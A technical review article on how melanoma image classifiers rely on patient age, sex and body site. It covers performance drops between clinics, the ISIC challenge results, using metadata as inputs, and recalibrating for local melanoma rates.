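Differences in the mix of lesions could produce much of the fall in specificity with age, even if the classifier does not respond to age itself. Marchetti and colleagues found that ADAE flagged 45% of nevi, 74% of seborrheic keratoses and 87% of lentigines, a group of flat brown spots that includes sun spots. In a hypothetical example, the non-melanomas are 90% nevi and 10% lentigines in younger patients, and 40% nevi and 60% lentigines in older ones. If ADAE flagged each type at the same rate in both age groups, specificity would be 51% in the younger group and 30% in the older.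 In New York, the measured specificity was 46% in patients under 65 and 24% in those 65 and older.

The effect of sun damage is harder to interpret. In the same study, ADAE's specificity was 33% for lesions surrounded by sun-damaged skin and 60% for other lesions. The classifier may have used the damaged skin as a shortcut. But sun spots and keratoses are more common on such skin, so the lesions themselves could also explain the lower specificity.

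A gap in accuracy is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, but it does not prove that one exists, and equal accuracy does not rule one out. The program that scored patients only by age group had an AUC of exactly 0.5 in both groups, so comparing the AUCs would not have revealed that it relied entirely on age.

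## What happens on patients from other clinics and countries

Melanoma classifiers usually do worse on images from clinics that supplied none of their training data, and in one test the result was no better than chance. Differences in patients' ages or the body sites photographed can contribute to the drop, because age and site then predict melanoma differently. But classifiers also lose accuracy between clinics when the broad age group and site stay the same, so most of the measured drops cannot be attributed to the mix of patients alone.

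### How a learned association fails

*Domain shifts in dermoscopic skin cancer datasets* (Fogelberg, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2023) sorts the melanomas and nevi in three ISIC collections by age and site. Its default group is patients over 30 with a lesion on the body, defined as the torso, arms or legs. The table gives the paper's counts for HAM10000 and BCN20000. Each odds ratio compares a group with the body lesions in the same collection.

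| Group | HAM10000, melanomas : nevi | BCN20000, melanomas : nevi | Odds ratio, HAM10000 | Odds ratio, BCN20000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body, over 30 | 465 : 4,234 (10%) | 1,918 : 2,721 (41%) | 1 | 1 |
| Aged 30 or under | 25 : 532 (4%) | 71 : 808 (8%) | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Head/neck, over 30 | 99 : 121 (45%) | 612 : 320 (66%) | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Palms/soles, over 30 | 15 : 203 (7%) | 192 : 105 (65%) | 0.67 | 2.6 |

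Melanoma is more common in every Barcelona group than in the corresponding HAM10000 group. In Barcelona, its association with the head and neck is weaker, its association with age is stronger, and its association with palms and soles is positive instead of negative. The HAM10000 ratio for palms and soles is based on 15 melanomas, so chance could explain why it is below 1 (95% confidence interval about 0.4 to 1.1), but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the two collections. Selection is a more likely cause, because most of the Barcelona lesions needed surgery, while HAM10000 includes thousands of nevi that doctors were only monitoring.

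A classifier that had learned the HAM10000 rates would badly underestimate the risk in Barcelona. Those rates predict about 459 melanomas among the 4,639 Barcelona body lesions, but there are 1,918.

Suppose a body lesion's appearance is five times as likely for a melanoma as for a nevus. By Bayes' rule, the odds of melanoma at the HAM10000 rates are 5 × 465/4,234, or 0.55, which is a probability of 35%. At the Barcelona rates, they are 5 × 1,918/2,721, or 3.5, a probability of 78%. A doctor in Barcelona who acted only on probabilities above 50% would leave this lesion alone based on the classifier's estimate of 35%, although most such lesions there are melanomas.

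The clinic could try to correct the classifier by multiplying all its odds by 6.4, the ratio of the two odds for body lesions. The next table applies this correction to equally suspicious lesions, one from each group.

| Group | Probability at HAM10000 rates | After the correction | Probability at Barcelona rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body, over 30 | 35% | 78% | 78% |
| Aged 30 or under | 19% | 60% | 31% |
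| Head/neck, over 30 | 80% | 96% | 91% |
| Palms/soles, over 30 | 27% | 70% | 90% |

The correction works for body lesions, but it puts the risk for young patients at nearly twice the Barcelona figure and leaves the risk on palms and soles too low. To get all four groups right, the clinic would need its own melanoma rate for each.

Almost none of this would show up in the pooled AUC. A score that ranks lesions only by the melanoma share of their group in HAM10000 has an AUC of 0.60 in HAM10000 and 0.62 in Barcelona. The reversal on palms and soles barely lowers the Barcelona AUC because only 4% of these images show palms or soles, and the stronger link with age outweighs it. Ranking the groups by their melanoma shares in Barcelona instead would raise the AUC there to 0.65.

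### How different the images are

Fogelberg and colleagues also measured differences in the images themselves, first comparing 450 melanomas and 450 nevi from each of HAM10000, BCN20000 and the MSK collection from New York. They found clear differences in brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness. The metadata do not record the cameras, so they treated the clinic as a stand-in for the equipment.

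They then compared the HAM10000 body group with each of ten other groups, using two measures:

- **Cosine similarity.** A network trained on everyday photographs turns each image into a list of numbers, and the measure is higher the more closely two lists point in the same direction.
- **Jensen–Shannon divergence.** This measures how far two distributions of pixel values differ, with 0 meaning that they are identical.

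Each comparison used 250 randomly drawn images per group, and the draw was repeated 30 times. Melanomas and nevi were compared separately, so that a higher share of melanomas in one group could not be mistaken for a difference in appearance. On both measures, the other HAM10000 groups were closest to the body group and the Barcelona groups were furthest from it, with New York in between.

As a check, Fogelberg and colleagues trained a network to tell images of the body group from images of another group. It did poorly when both sets came from the body group, as it should, and better on the New York and Barcelona groups. Its results broadly agreed with cosine similarity (correlations of −0.71 for melanomas and −0.76 for nevi). The researchers did not use it as their main measure because duplicates in the archive could distort its results.

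They conclude that age and site add to the difference between clinics, because some of the Barcelona and New York groups defined by age or site lay at a different distance from the HAM10000 body group than the default groups did. The differences within HAM10000 were much less distinct than those between clinics.

### One classifier on ten groups of patients

To see how these differences affect a classifier, Fogelberg and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, on 372 melanomas and 3,387 nevi from the HAM10000 body group. In the same team's follow-up, *Mitigating the Influence of Domain Shift in Skin Lesion Classification*, Chamarthi, Maron and colleagues (2023) trained the same type of network on the same group and reported its AUC on the ten other groups.

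| Group | HAM10000 | BCN20000 | MSK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body, over 30 | Training group | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Aged 30 or under | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Head/neck, over 30 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Palms/soles, over 30 | 0.82 | 0.62 | Too few images |

The classifier ranked lesions no better than chance on New York patients who were in the same broad age group as the training patients and had lesions on the same parts of the body. It did far better on lesions on palms and soles from HAM10000, although it had never been trained on lesions from those sites. Only 15 of these lesions were melanomas, so the true AUC could plausibly be between about 0.69 and 0.95.

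The classifier did better on body lesions from Barcelona than on those from New York, even though the Barcelona images differ more from the training images. The choice of nevi may explain this. Doctors in New York had excised most of the nevi in the MSK sets because they looked suspicious, whereas a classifier trained on HAM10000 has learned to separate melanomas from many ordinary-looking nevi.

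This experiment covers only one way an association can fail. The classifier was trained on body lesions in patients over 30, so it could not learn that melanoma is common on the head or rare in the young. Its poor results on head lesions and young patients come from unfamiliar images or harder lesions. It could still have learned an association with sex, or with age among patients between 31 and 85.

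Chamarthi and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which rises with the share of melanomas in the test set, so comparing clinics on it without that share is misleading. The classifier scored 0.73 on head and neck lesions in Barcelona and 0.34 on body lesions in New York. Random scores would get about 0.66 and 0.31, so the classifier was close to chance in both.

Training on unlabelled images from the new clinic can recover part of the lost performance. Fogelberg and colleagues included such images when training a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which applies adversarial training to the source of the image instead of to age or sex. The AUC improved in eight of the ten groups, but not for the youngest patients in HAM10000 or New York.

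Chamarthi and colleagues tested eight such methods. At best, they raised the AUC from 0.65 to 0.78 on body lesions from Barcelona and from 0.51 to 0.64 on those from New York. These gains suggest that some of the original loss came from how the images looked, since the diagnoses and patients stayed the same. None of the methods improved the AUC for New York patients aged 30 or under.

### The 2019 challenge

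*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) analysed the results of the 2019 ISIC challenge, in which 64 teams submitted 129 algorithms that used only the image. The organisers ranked the algorithms by balanced accuracy, which is the share of each diagnosis's images classified correctly, averaged across diagnoses so that rare ones count as much as nevi.

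The best algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on the HAM10000 test images and 58.8% on those from Barcelona. Its average AUC over the diagnoses fell much less, from 0.981 to 0.907. Across all the algorithms, balanced accuracy was 22.3 percentage points lower on the Barcelona images.

The drop probably has more to do with the difficulty of the Barcelona lesions, which the hospital had chosen to include hard cases, than with poor generalisation. Combalia and colleagues interpret it as poor generalisation, but Barcelona had also supplied training images, so the comparison is not an external test. The algorithms were tested on new lesions from a hospital whose patients, doctors and equipment were already represented in the training data.

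The test set included images from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina, none of which contributed to the training data. These are probably the images labelled "external" in the breakdown by source. The table gives the average share of lesions that the 25 best algorithms classified correctly.

| Source or site | Melanomas | Nevi |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 70% | 74% |
| "External" images | 75% | 92% |
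| Vienna follow-up programme | 0% | 99% |
| Torso | 69% | 84% |
| Head/neck | 64% | 34% |
| Palms/soles | 80% | 72% |

The algorithms did better on the "external" images than on images from Barcelona, so they can do worse on images from a clinic represented in their training data than on images from a new clinic if the first clinic's lesions are harder to classify.

All 25 algorithms classified every melanoma from the Vienna follow-up programme in the test set as a nevus. A shortcut based on the image source would produce this result. Under 1% of the programme's images in HAM10000 show melanomas, so an algorithm that recognised its MoleMax camera could classify nearly all of its images as nevi and rarely be wrong. The result does not prove that the algorithms relied on the camera, because the test set probably contained very few of these melanomas, and melanomas found by monitoring may be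 early ones that look like nevi.

On palms and soles, the algorithms recognised more melanomas than on the torso but also misclassified more nevi as melanoma (19% against 9%). This fits the training data. In HAM10000 and BCN20000 combined, melanomas make up 40% of palm and sole lesions and 26% of body lesions (calculated from Fogelberg and colleagues' counts), so an algorithm trained on both could learn to classify lesions as melanoma more readily when they are on palms and soles. Training on HAM10000 alone could have the opposite effect.

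The low figure for nevi on the head and neck is easy to misread because the algorithms chose among many diagnoses. They called 12% of these nevi melanoma, only slightly more than on the torso. They labelled most of the other misclassified nevi as basal cell carcinomas or various keratoses. The algorithms also mistook 15% of melanomas on the head and neck for actinic keratosis. On the torso, they mistook less than 1% of melanomas for actinic keratosis and 21% for nevi. They may have used the site to choose between diagnoses, or lesions on the head and neck may look different. Combalia and colleagues suggest that sun damage plays a part.

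Patients at a new clinic also have diseases that are missing from the training data. The 25 best algorithms classified 47% of such lesions as malignant, although most were scars, inflammation or other harmless conditions. Dermatologists recognised that 26% of these lesions fell outside the diagnoses in the training data, while the algorithms identified 6% on average.

### A larger external test

Another research group trained networks on the 2019 challenge's training images and tested them on AISC-2021, a separate set of 26,591 dermoscopic images. The networks were significantly less accurate on its melanomas, nevi and actinic keratoses than on ISIC images.

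The networks misclassified 31.1% of melanomas when the task was to diagnose melanoma, and they did no better on thick melanomas than on thin ones. When the task was to sort lesions into suspicious and harmless, they identified 99.7% of the lesions that needed attention, but only by marking 92.7% of all lesions as suspicious.

A network could flag almost every new image if it scored them all higher than the images the researchers used to choose the threshold. Different cameras, older patients or skin with more sun damage could cause this. The overall figures are not enough to distinguish these causes.

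ADAE performed well in an external test, with an AUC of 0.92 in the prospective German study, which covered eight hospitals and four camera set-ups. Marchetti and colleagues note that it was trained only on public dermoscopic images. ADAE combines many networks trained on images from several clinics, while the classifier whose performance fell to chance in New York was a single network trained on fewer than 4,000 images from HAM10000. ADAE's broader training is a plausible reason for its better result, but this is not established because the two tests also used different lesions.

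Two recent studies of external data concern ordinary photographs. *DermAI* (2025) took eight types of network trained on Brazilian smartphone images, tested them on other collections, and concluded that differences between datasets significantly limit such systems. *Domain Adaptation for Skin Lesion* examined models trained on dermoscopy but used on clinical photographs, and found that DANN generalised better than methods that used labelled examples. Here the type of image changes along with the patients, so the results provide little evidence about age, sex or site.

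### Melanoma on palms, soles and nails

Acral melanoma grows on the palms and soles or under the nails. It is the most common type of melanoma in Asian people, according to Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) in *Acral melanoma detection using a convolutional neural network for dermoscopy images*. *Pattern Analysis of Benign and Malignant Atypical Melanocytic Skin Lesions* describes it as the most common type in non-white populations generally, including people of African descent. These rankings refer to its share of melanomas, and countries where that share is large tend to have few melanomas overall.

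Acral melanoma also differs biologically from the common types. Ultraviolet light does not cause it, and it has different mutations. A classifier that had learned to treat sun-damaged skin as a sign of melanoma would therefore not be expected to do well on it.

The ISIC collections contain few acral melanomas. Only five of the 584 melanomas in the 2020 training set are on palms or soles, so missing every one would barely affect the overall result. A hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of other melanomas but 60% of acral ones would have an overall sensitivity of 89.7% in a population where 1% of melanomas are acral, and 75% in one where half are.

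Shah, Arya and colleagues (2020), in *4320 Acral, Head and Neck Melanoma Subtype Classification Performance*, tested whether the shortage of examples matters. They trained a network on the 2018 challenge set, which by their count has 10 acral melanomas and 97 acral nevi.

| Test set | Melanomas | Nevi | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not acral | 117 | 200 | 0.805 |
| Acral | 201 | 161 | 0.763 |
| Head/neck | 199 | 128 | 0.838 |

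They then repeated the acral training images ten times to give them more weight, but the AUC on acral lesions stayed about the same, at 0.756. They conclude that classifiers can learn the relevant features from other lesions and that separate datasets for subtypes may be unnecessary.

That conclusion is stronger than the results support. With test sets of this size, the acral AUC could be anywhere from about 0.11 lower than the non-acral AUC to slightly higher. Repeating ten melanomas adds no new examples, so the fact that it didn't help does not show whether a few hundred different ones would. The researchers do not give the source of their test images, so the test may not have been external. An AUC of 0.76 is also modest for either type of lesion.

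Yu and colleagues collected a dataset of acral lesions, with 350 melanoma images from 81 patients and 374 nevus images from 194 patients. All the diagnoses were confirmed under the microscope. The dataset has more than twenty times as many acral melanoma images as HAM10000. But it averages more than four images per melanoma patient, so the number of patients is a better guide than the number of images to how much variety a network can learn.

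Moleanalyzer Pro did well on palms and soles but little better than chance under the nails, so good results on palms and soles would not show that a classifier works for all acral melanomas. Results from one population also do not establish how well a classifier works on dark skin. In an independent test on clinical photographs, other researchers found that leading algorithms performed markedly worse, especially for patients with the two darkest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which are based on how skin responds to the sun.

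### Children and young adults

There is even less evidence for children. Fogelberg and colleagues found too few patients under 15 in the three collections to form a separate group. Minors account for roughly 15% of the images in each of their three groups aged 30 or under, so the AUCs of 0.58 to 0.65 mostly describe young adults. Together, these groups contain 133 melanomas.

Melanoma often looks different in children, and the usual ABCDE warning signs (asymmetry, irregular border, uneven colour, large diameter and evolution) do not work well for them. Fogelberg and colleagues suggest this is one reason DANN failed to help the youngest groups from HAM10000 and New York. But DANN did help the youngest group from Barcelona, which had a similar share of minors, so the presence of children cannot fully explain the failure. The Barcelona group was also larger and had more melanomas.

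The thousands of children's moles in the archive's SONIC collection cannot fill this gap, because all of them are benign. A researcher could use them to measure how often a classifier wrongly flags a child's mole, but not how many childhood melanomas it misses. ADAE caught all 14 melanomas in German patients under 35, which is encouraging, but those patients were adults.

### Latin American patients

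Most ISIC images come from Europe, North America and Australia. *A dataset of skin lesion images collected in Argentina* (Ricci Lara, Rodríguez Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2023) added a collection from the Hospital Italiano in Buenos Aires so that hospitals could test classifiers on local patients. The collection has 1,616 images, 1,270 of them dermoscopic, of 1,246 lesions from 623 patients.

The Argentine patients are 62 years old on average, which is older than the average in the 2020 challenge set, even among its melanoma patients. The dermoscopic images include 194 melanomas and 549 nevi, so melanomas make up 26% of these two diagnoses combined. That share is between those in HAM10000 and BCN20000, so moving from Vienna or Barcelona to Argentina would change the melanoma rate less than moving from Vienna to Barcelona.

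Skin tone does not differ much either. Of the 566 patients with a recorded Fitzpatrick type, 495 (87%) have one of the two lightest types, and none has either of the two darkest. Good results on these images would not show that a classifier works on dark skin. Ricci Lara and colleagues also caution that one hospital does not represent the whole country.

Their selection rules also affect anatomical site. They chose cases for a project to develop AI tools, left out many diagnoses that the hospital normally photographs, and removed or cropped images of faces to protect patients' identities. The collection may therefore be less useful for testing classifiers on facial lesions, where they have had particular trouble. The Brazilian images that Raumanns and colleagues used for testing are smartphone photographs, so the type of image changes along with the country.

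### How much of a drop comes from age, sex or site

The AUCs for Fogelberg and colleagues' groups allow a rough estimate of how much the mix of patients matters. The classifier's average AUC over the four Barcelona groups, weighted by number of images, is 0.634. It would be 0.640 if Barcelona had the same proportions of young patients, head lesions and sole lesions as HAM10000, so the difference in mix changes the average by less than 0.01.

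Changing the clinic affects the AUC much more than changing the patient group. Outside HAM10000, the AUC is 0.05 to 0.07 lower for patients aged 30 or under, 0.13 to 0.17 lower for the head and neck, and 0.20 lower for palms and soles. The AUCs of the Barcelona groups differ from one another by at most 0.07, and some of those differences are no larger than the variation between training runs.

This estimate uses broad groups, so it does not rule out an effect of age. If a classifier had learned that wrinkled skin suggests melanoma, and this was less true among New York patients over 30, the estimate would count the resulting errors as an effect of the clinic. Fogelberg and colleagues also did not group patients by sex, reasoning that melanoma is about equally common in men and women and that no clinic would see only one sex. But the association between sex and melanoma reverses between sources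 in the archive, and the researchers also acknowledge that differences in skin and hair could make sex worth studying.

Clinics' datasets also differ in other ways. *BenchMD* (2023), a benchmark that trains on BCN20000 and tests on HAM10000 and Brazilian images, lists differences in country, collection years and how finely each dataset divides its diagnoses. Skin tone may differ too, but Combalia and colleagues had no labels for it in the 2019 test set. Differences in how severe the melanomas are and why the benign lesions were photographed may matter most, and a test of image brightness or colour would not detect them.

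Test labels can also be wrong. *Assessing the Generalizability of Deep Learning Models* tested networks on Danish, Queensland and ISIC 2020 images. Malignant lesions made up 28% of the Danish set and 39% of the Queensland set. For the 2020 set, the paper lists 5,995 malignant images, about ten times the 584 melanomas in ISIC's own count, although melanoma is the set's only malignant class. If the networks were scored against those labels, a low result on the 2020 set would be due as much to label errors as to differences between patients.

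Researchers can attribute a drop in performance to one variable only if they change that variable and nothing else. They can train one classifier on images in which age is associated with melanoma and another on the same number of images in which it is not, then test both on the same external patients. Cameras, skin tone and diagnostic criteria would affect both classifiers, so a difference between their results would point to the association. The experiment that reversed the link between sex and melanoma came close to this design, and AUC fell by about 6% in its moderate version. Nobody has reported an equivalent figure for age or body site in melanoma classifiers trained on the archive.

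## Giving the classifier age, sex and site as inputs

Researchers can give a classifier the patient's age, sex and lesion site directly, rather than leaving it to pick up signs of them from the image. The winners of several ISIC challenges did so. The extra inputs improved weak image networks noticeably and strong ones very little, and the main comparisons did not measure the gain separately on images from new clinics. The clearer advantage is that a clinic can correct for a variable it supplies itself much more easily than for an association the classifier learned from pixels.

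### Why age is evidence, and whose melanoma rates it brings

*Integrating Patient Data Into Skin Cancer Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Höhn, Hekler and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which dermatologists classified lesions somewhat better when they received the patient's age, sex and lesion site and an ordinary photograph along with the dermoscopic image. The photograph may explain part of the improvement.

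Age helps predict melanoma even among lesions that doctors already suspect. In the set of 656 suspicious lesions, melanomas made up 8% of lesions in patients under 35 and 54% in patients aged 55 to 74. If an image fits melanoma and nevus equally well, the chance of melanoma is about 8% in a patient of 20 and 54% in a patient of 70. A classifier that did not use age would give both lesions the same score.

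The objection to these inputs is that a network learns the melanoma rates for each age, sex and site from the archive, where they depend on which patients the clinics photographed. Ha, Liu and Liu (2020), in *Identifying Melanoma Images using EfficientNet Ensemble*, trained on two sets of ISIC images, one with 1.76% melanomas and the other with 17.85%. Ahammed (2025), in *Skin Lesion Classification Using Dermoscopic Images and Clinical Metadata Insights*, used 17,060 archive images chosen so that exactly half were melanomas, a share that no clinic has. A network cannot infer from a patient's age how common melanoma is among patients of that age at the clinic using it.

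### How the variables enter the network

A network accepts only numbers, so researchers first have to encode the record. In *Skin Lesion Classification Using Ensembles of Multi-Resolution EfficientNets with Meta Data*, Gessert, Nielsen and colleagues (2019) describe their winning entry in the 2019 challenge. They encoded age as a single number, and sex and site as one-hot codes (rows of zeros with a single 1 marking the category). The record of a 45-year-old woman with a lesion on the lower extremity would become 45 for age, 0 1 for sex and 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 for site, with the eight sites in alphabetical order.

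Numbering the sites instead would impose a meaningless order. Roge, Ting and colleagues, in *Deep ensemble learning using a demographic machine learning risk stratifier*, describe their encoding as one-hot but list sites numbered from 0 to 13, which places the chest (3) between the back (2) and the ear (4). ISIC has also changed how it records site, so a network with eight site inputs can use the new hierarchical field only after someone translates it into the old categories.

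Missing values also need a code. Gessert and colleagues used all zeros for a missing sex or site and −5 for a missing age, because 0 is a real age in the data. Other ways of filling gaps can leak the diagnosis. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) filled each gap with the most common value in the lesion's own disease class. If that value were "back" for melanomas and "face" for keratoses, the filled-in site would reveal the label. A clinic could not fill gaps this way for a new patient, whose diagnosis is unknown.

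The usual way to combine the two kinds of data is to append the encoded record to the list of image features before the last layer. Lyakhov, Lyakhova and Nagornov (2022), in *System for the Recognizing of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, give the formula, which in simplified form is

score for a diagnosis = weighted sum of image features + weighted sum of metadata

With only two diagnoses, the difference between their scores is the log odds, so adding a number to that difference multiplies the odds. If "head/neck" adds 1 and "torso" adds 0, the classifier gives a lesion on the head or neck 2.7 times the odds of melanoma that it gives an identical lesion on the torso. The odds ratio between these sites in the 2020 training set is also 2.7.

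Ha and colleagues passed the metadata through two small layers, but their last layer still added the image and metadata parts. Gessert and colleagues put another layer after joining the two parts, so that the image and metadata could interact. Such a network can learn that a pattern of pigment along the skin's ridges matters only on palms and soles. A network that only adds the two parts is less flexible, but its metadata part is easier to inspect and replace.

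A separate model can also turn the metadata into a risk score. Roge and colleagues fed such a score into their image networks as one extra feature. Höhn and colleagues describe another study that multiplied an image network's output by the output of a model based on age and sex. This counts age twice if the image network already gives older-looking skin a higher score.

### The winners of the 2019 and 2020 challenges

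Gessert and colleagues first trained their networks on images alone. They then froze them and trained only the metadata layers and the layers that follow the point where image and metadata features are combined. They compared the results by cross-validation, in which each fifth of the training data serves once as the test set, and on the challenge's official test set. The organisers ranked entries by balanced accuracy, also called mean sensitivity.

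| Measure | Images only | With metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Mean sensitivity, cross-validation | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| Mean sensitivity, official test | 63.6% | 63.4% |
| Melanoma AUC, official test | 0.928 | 0.931 |

In cross-validation, adding metadata improved one of the weakest networks from 65.3% to 69.1%, but the best single network only from 68.8% to 69.0%. Gessert and colleagues suggest that metadata help networks that do not make full use of the image.

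They attribute the lack of improvement on the official test to its "unknown" class, which makes up 2,047 of the 8,238 test images according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*. Their own training images for this class had no metadata, so the network could learn that a missing record meant "unknown". To prevent this, they randomly blanked 10% of the metadata values during training, but the AUC for the unknown class still fell from 0.775 to 0.612 when they added metadata.

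This explanation is plausible, but the other diagnoses gained little from metadata either. Their average AUC was 0.941 without it and 0.940 with it. The unknown images probably affected these figures too, because they count as negatives for every other diagnosis.

ISIC designed the 2020 challenge to assess the value of clinical context. Ha and colleagues won it with ADAE, which combines 18 networks. Four of them received metadata, along with the image's file size and the number of images of the patient. Neither of these two inputs is a medical fact about the lesion. File size may depend on the clinic's camera and software, and the number of images may depend on how the clinic follows its patients.

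Ha and colleagues found that the image-only networks did better overall, but this is not a fair test of metadata because two of the four metadata networks used the smallest images. For one pair with the same design, image size and training settings, the AUC on the main test set was 0.9299 without metadata and 0.9302 with it. Ha and colleagues kept the metadata networks in their winning ensemble because varied ensembles tend to do better, but they do not report the ensemble's score without those networks.

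The gain may be small partly because a strong network already gets much of the same information from the image. Body site is also a weak predictor in this dataset, where a score based on site alone has an AUC of only 0.57.

### A risk score on HAM10000

Roge and colleagues report a much larger gain. They took the roughly 2,200 images of melanomas and benign keratoses in HAM10000 and trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict melanoma from age, sex and site alone. Its AUC was 0.710. Adding its score to five image networks raised their average AUC from 0.813 to 0.878.

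This is more than the risk score should add. If the risk score and image score were independent and both followed bell curves of equal width, the combined AUC would be about 0.85. The expected gain would be even smaller if the networks already use some signs of age in the image.

Part of the excess could come from repeated photographs of the same lesion. Roge and colleagues do not say whether they kept all photographs of a lesion on the same side of the split. If they did not, a particular combination of age, sex and site could help the random forest match a test image to a lesion from training. They also chose the random forest from nine methods by its AUC on the test images, which tends to inflate the result.

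The task was also unusual in leaving out nevi, the most common benign lesions in the archive. Melanomas and keratoses are both typical of older patients, so the gain does not show how much age would help to separate melanomas from nevi.

### The 2024 challenge and other comparisons

The 2024 challenge used images from 3D total-body photography, not dermoscopy. Kurtansky, Gillis and colleagues (2025), in *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography*, retrained the final stage of the winning entry with different sets of inputs. Adding age, sex, site and the name of the hospital to the images raised the AUC from 0.922 to 0.937 for all skin cancers and from 0.929 to 0.940 for melanoma. With these added inputs, doctors would have to examine 373 lesions for each melanoma found, instead of 447, to catch 80% of the melanomas.

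This result is hard to interpret because the inputs included the hospital's name, from which a model can learn how common cancer is in each hospital's images. That information is useless at a hospital absent from the training data. Kurtansky and colleagues did not test age, sex and site without the hospital's name. They advise clinics to check such models on local patients and recalibrate them if necessary.

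All 11 studies reviewed by Höhn and colleagues reported some improvement from patient data, but the size of the gain varied widely. In one, accuracy rose from 61% to 85% on a dataset of only 300 images. In another, accuracy was 72.1% without patient data and 72.0% with it, although a second measure rose slightly. A third improved from 83% to 88%, but its inputs included whether the lesion contained melanocytic cells, which is almost part of the diagnosis.

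Extra information can also make a model worse. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested three general-purpose AI models on photographs taken by patients, with and without patient-reported information. With the information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on all four measures of agreement, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview got worse on all four.

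### Whether the gains hold at new clinics

The official 2019 test comes closest to a comparison on external dermoscopic images, because some of its images came from countries that supplied no training data. Metadata did not improve overall performance on that test, but Gessert and colleagues do not report results separately for the images from those countries. Roge and colleagues tested only on HAM10000 and say they would need another institution's images to judge how well their result generalises.

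Two of the hospitals in the 2024 test set, which account for 207 of its 935 patients, had supplied no training images. Kurtansky and colleagues do not report results with and without metadata separately for these hospitals. The clinical studies of ADAE in New York and Germany tested the full system, so they do not show what the metadata contributed.

### One lesion at different melanoma shares

Bayes' rule shows what a classifier carries over from its training data. Suppose a lesion's appearance is 20 times as likely in a melanoma as in a benign lesion. The table applies this likelihood ratio to Ha and colleagues' two sets of images and to Ahammed's balanced dataset.

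| Melanoma share | Odds before seeing the image | Odds after (× 20) | Probability of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.76% | 0.018 | 0.36 | 26% |
| 17.85% | 0.217 | 4.35 | 81% |
| 50% | 1 | 20 | 95% |

A well-calibrated classifier trained at the 17.85% share would give this lesion a probability of 81%. A clinic with a share of 1.76% can correct the odds as in the Barcelona example, without retraining the classifier:

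corrected odds = classifier's odds × (odds of melanoma at the clinic / odds of melanoma in the training data)

Here the correction is 4.35 × 0.018/0.217 = 0.36, which gives the right probability of 26%.

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) developed a version of this correction that also handles poorly calibrated networks. It needs an estimate of how common each class is at the new clinic, but no labelled images from there. It reduced the rate of wrong decisions by an average of 25% across medical image tasks, which did not include dermoscopy. Only one of 53 papers that had used the same datasets mentioned recalibration.

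The method assumes that images within each class look the same in both places. Godau and colleagues' tests met this assumption because they changed only the class proportions. A clinic with older patients would violate it even with an identical camera, because its benign lesions would include more sun spots and keratoses. Correcting each age group separately removes part of this problem.

### Correcting for age at a new clinic

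Suppose melanomas made up 5% of the training lesions from patients under 65 and 40% of those from older patients. Among the lesions Marchetti and colleagues studied in New York, the shares were 10% (36 of 349) and 23% (59 of 254). As in Barcelona, each age group therefore needs its own correction.

For a lesion with a likelihood ratio of 4, a classifier that receives the patient's age and has learned the share of melanomas at each age in the training data would give a melanoma probability of 17% at age 50 and 73% at age 70. The New York clinic would multiply the odds by 2.2 for the younger patient and by 0.45 for the older one, which gives the correct probabilities for that clinic, 32% and 55%.

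A second classifier receives only the image and infers age from sun damage. In its training images, everyone aged 65 or over had sun-damaged skin and nobody younger did. The next table shows the results of applying the same corrections to its scores, assuming that sun damage is unrelated to melanoma among people of the same age.

| Age | Sun-damaged skin | Classifier's probability | After the correction for age | Right probability in New York |
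|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | 17% | 32% | 32% |
| 50 | Yes | 73% | 85% | 32% |
| 70 | No | 17% | 9% | 55% |
| 70 | Yes | 73% | 55% | 55% |

When a patient's skin does not match their age, the correction makes the error worse. This would happen often in New York, where 518 of the 603 lesions were on sun-damaged skin. Only 254 lesions came from patients aged 65 or over, so at least 264 of the lesions on sun-damaged skin came from younger patients.

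To correct the second classifier, the clinic would have to know what the classifier had inferred about age from each image. The clinic could instead recalibrate the scores on its own diagnosed lesions, but it would need enough melanomas for each combination of age and skin type. The New York study collected 95 melanomas in about nine months.

A network that is given a patient's age may still infer age from the image. If it receives the exact age throughout training, wrinkles add little information about age, so it is less likely to learn to rely on them. Gessert and colleagues finished training their image networks before adding the metadata, so the metadata could not affect which image features those networks learned to use.

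When a classifier takes age as an input, researchers can change the recorded age from 70 to 20, leave the image as it is, and measure how much the melanoma score changes. This experiment is impossible with a photograph alone. The result would show how much the network relies on the age it receives, but not how much it still relies on wrinkles and sun damage in the image.

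## Training methods that weaken the dependence

Researchers can try to make a classifier depend less on age, sex or site by changing the training data so that these variables no longer predict the diagnosis, or by changing the training procedure so that the network's features contain less information about them. Changing the data is simpler and better justified. On dermoscopic images, methods that act on the features have brought small and inconsistent gains, and removing all information about a variable from the features forces errors whenever melanoma is more common in one group than in another.

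### Balancing the diagnosis within each group

Sex stops predicting the label when the malignant share is the same for men and women, which equal numbers of men and women do not guarantee. The first row of the table gives the counts in the archive images that Raumanns and colleagues cleaned. The other rows show what would remain after three ways of discarding images at random.

| Dataset | Women, malignant | Women, benign | Men, malignant | Men, benign | Odds ratio, women against men |
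|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 3,012 | 13,207 | 4,062 | 15,603 | 0.88 |
| As many men as women | 3,012 | 13,207 | 3,350 | 12,869 | 0.88 |
| As many benign as malignant | 3,012 | 3,243 | 4,062 | 3,831 | 0.88 |
| Same malignant share in each sex | 3,012 | 13,207 | 3,558 | 15,603 | 1 |

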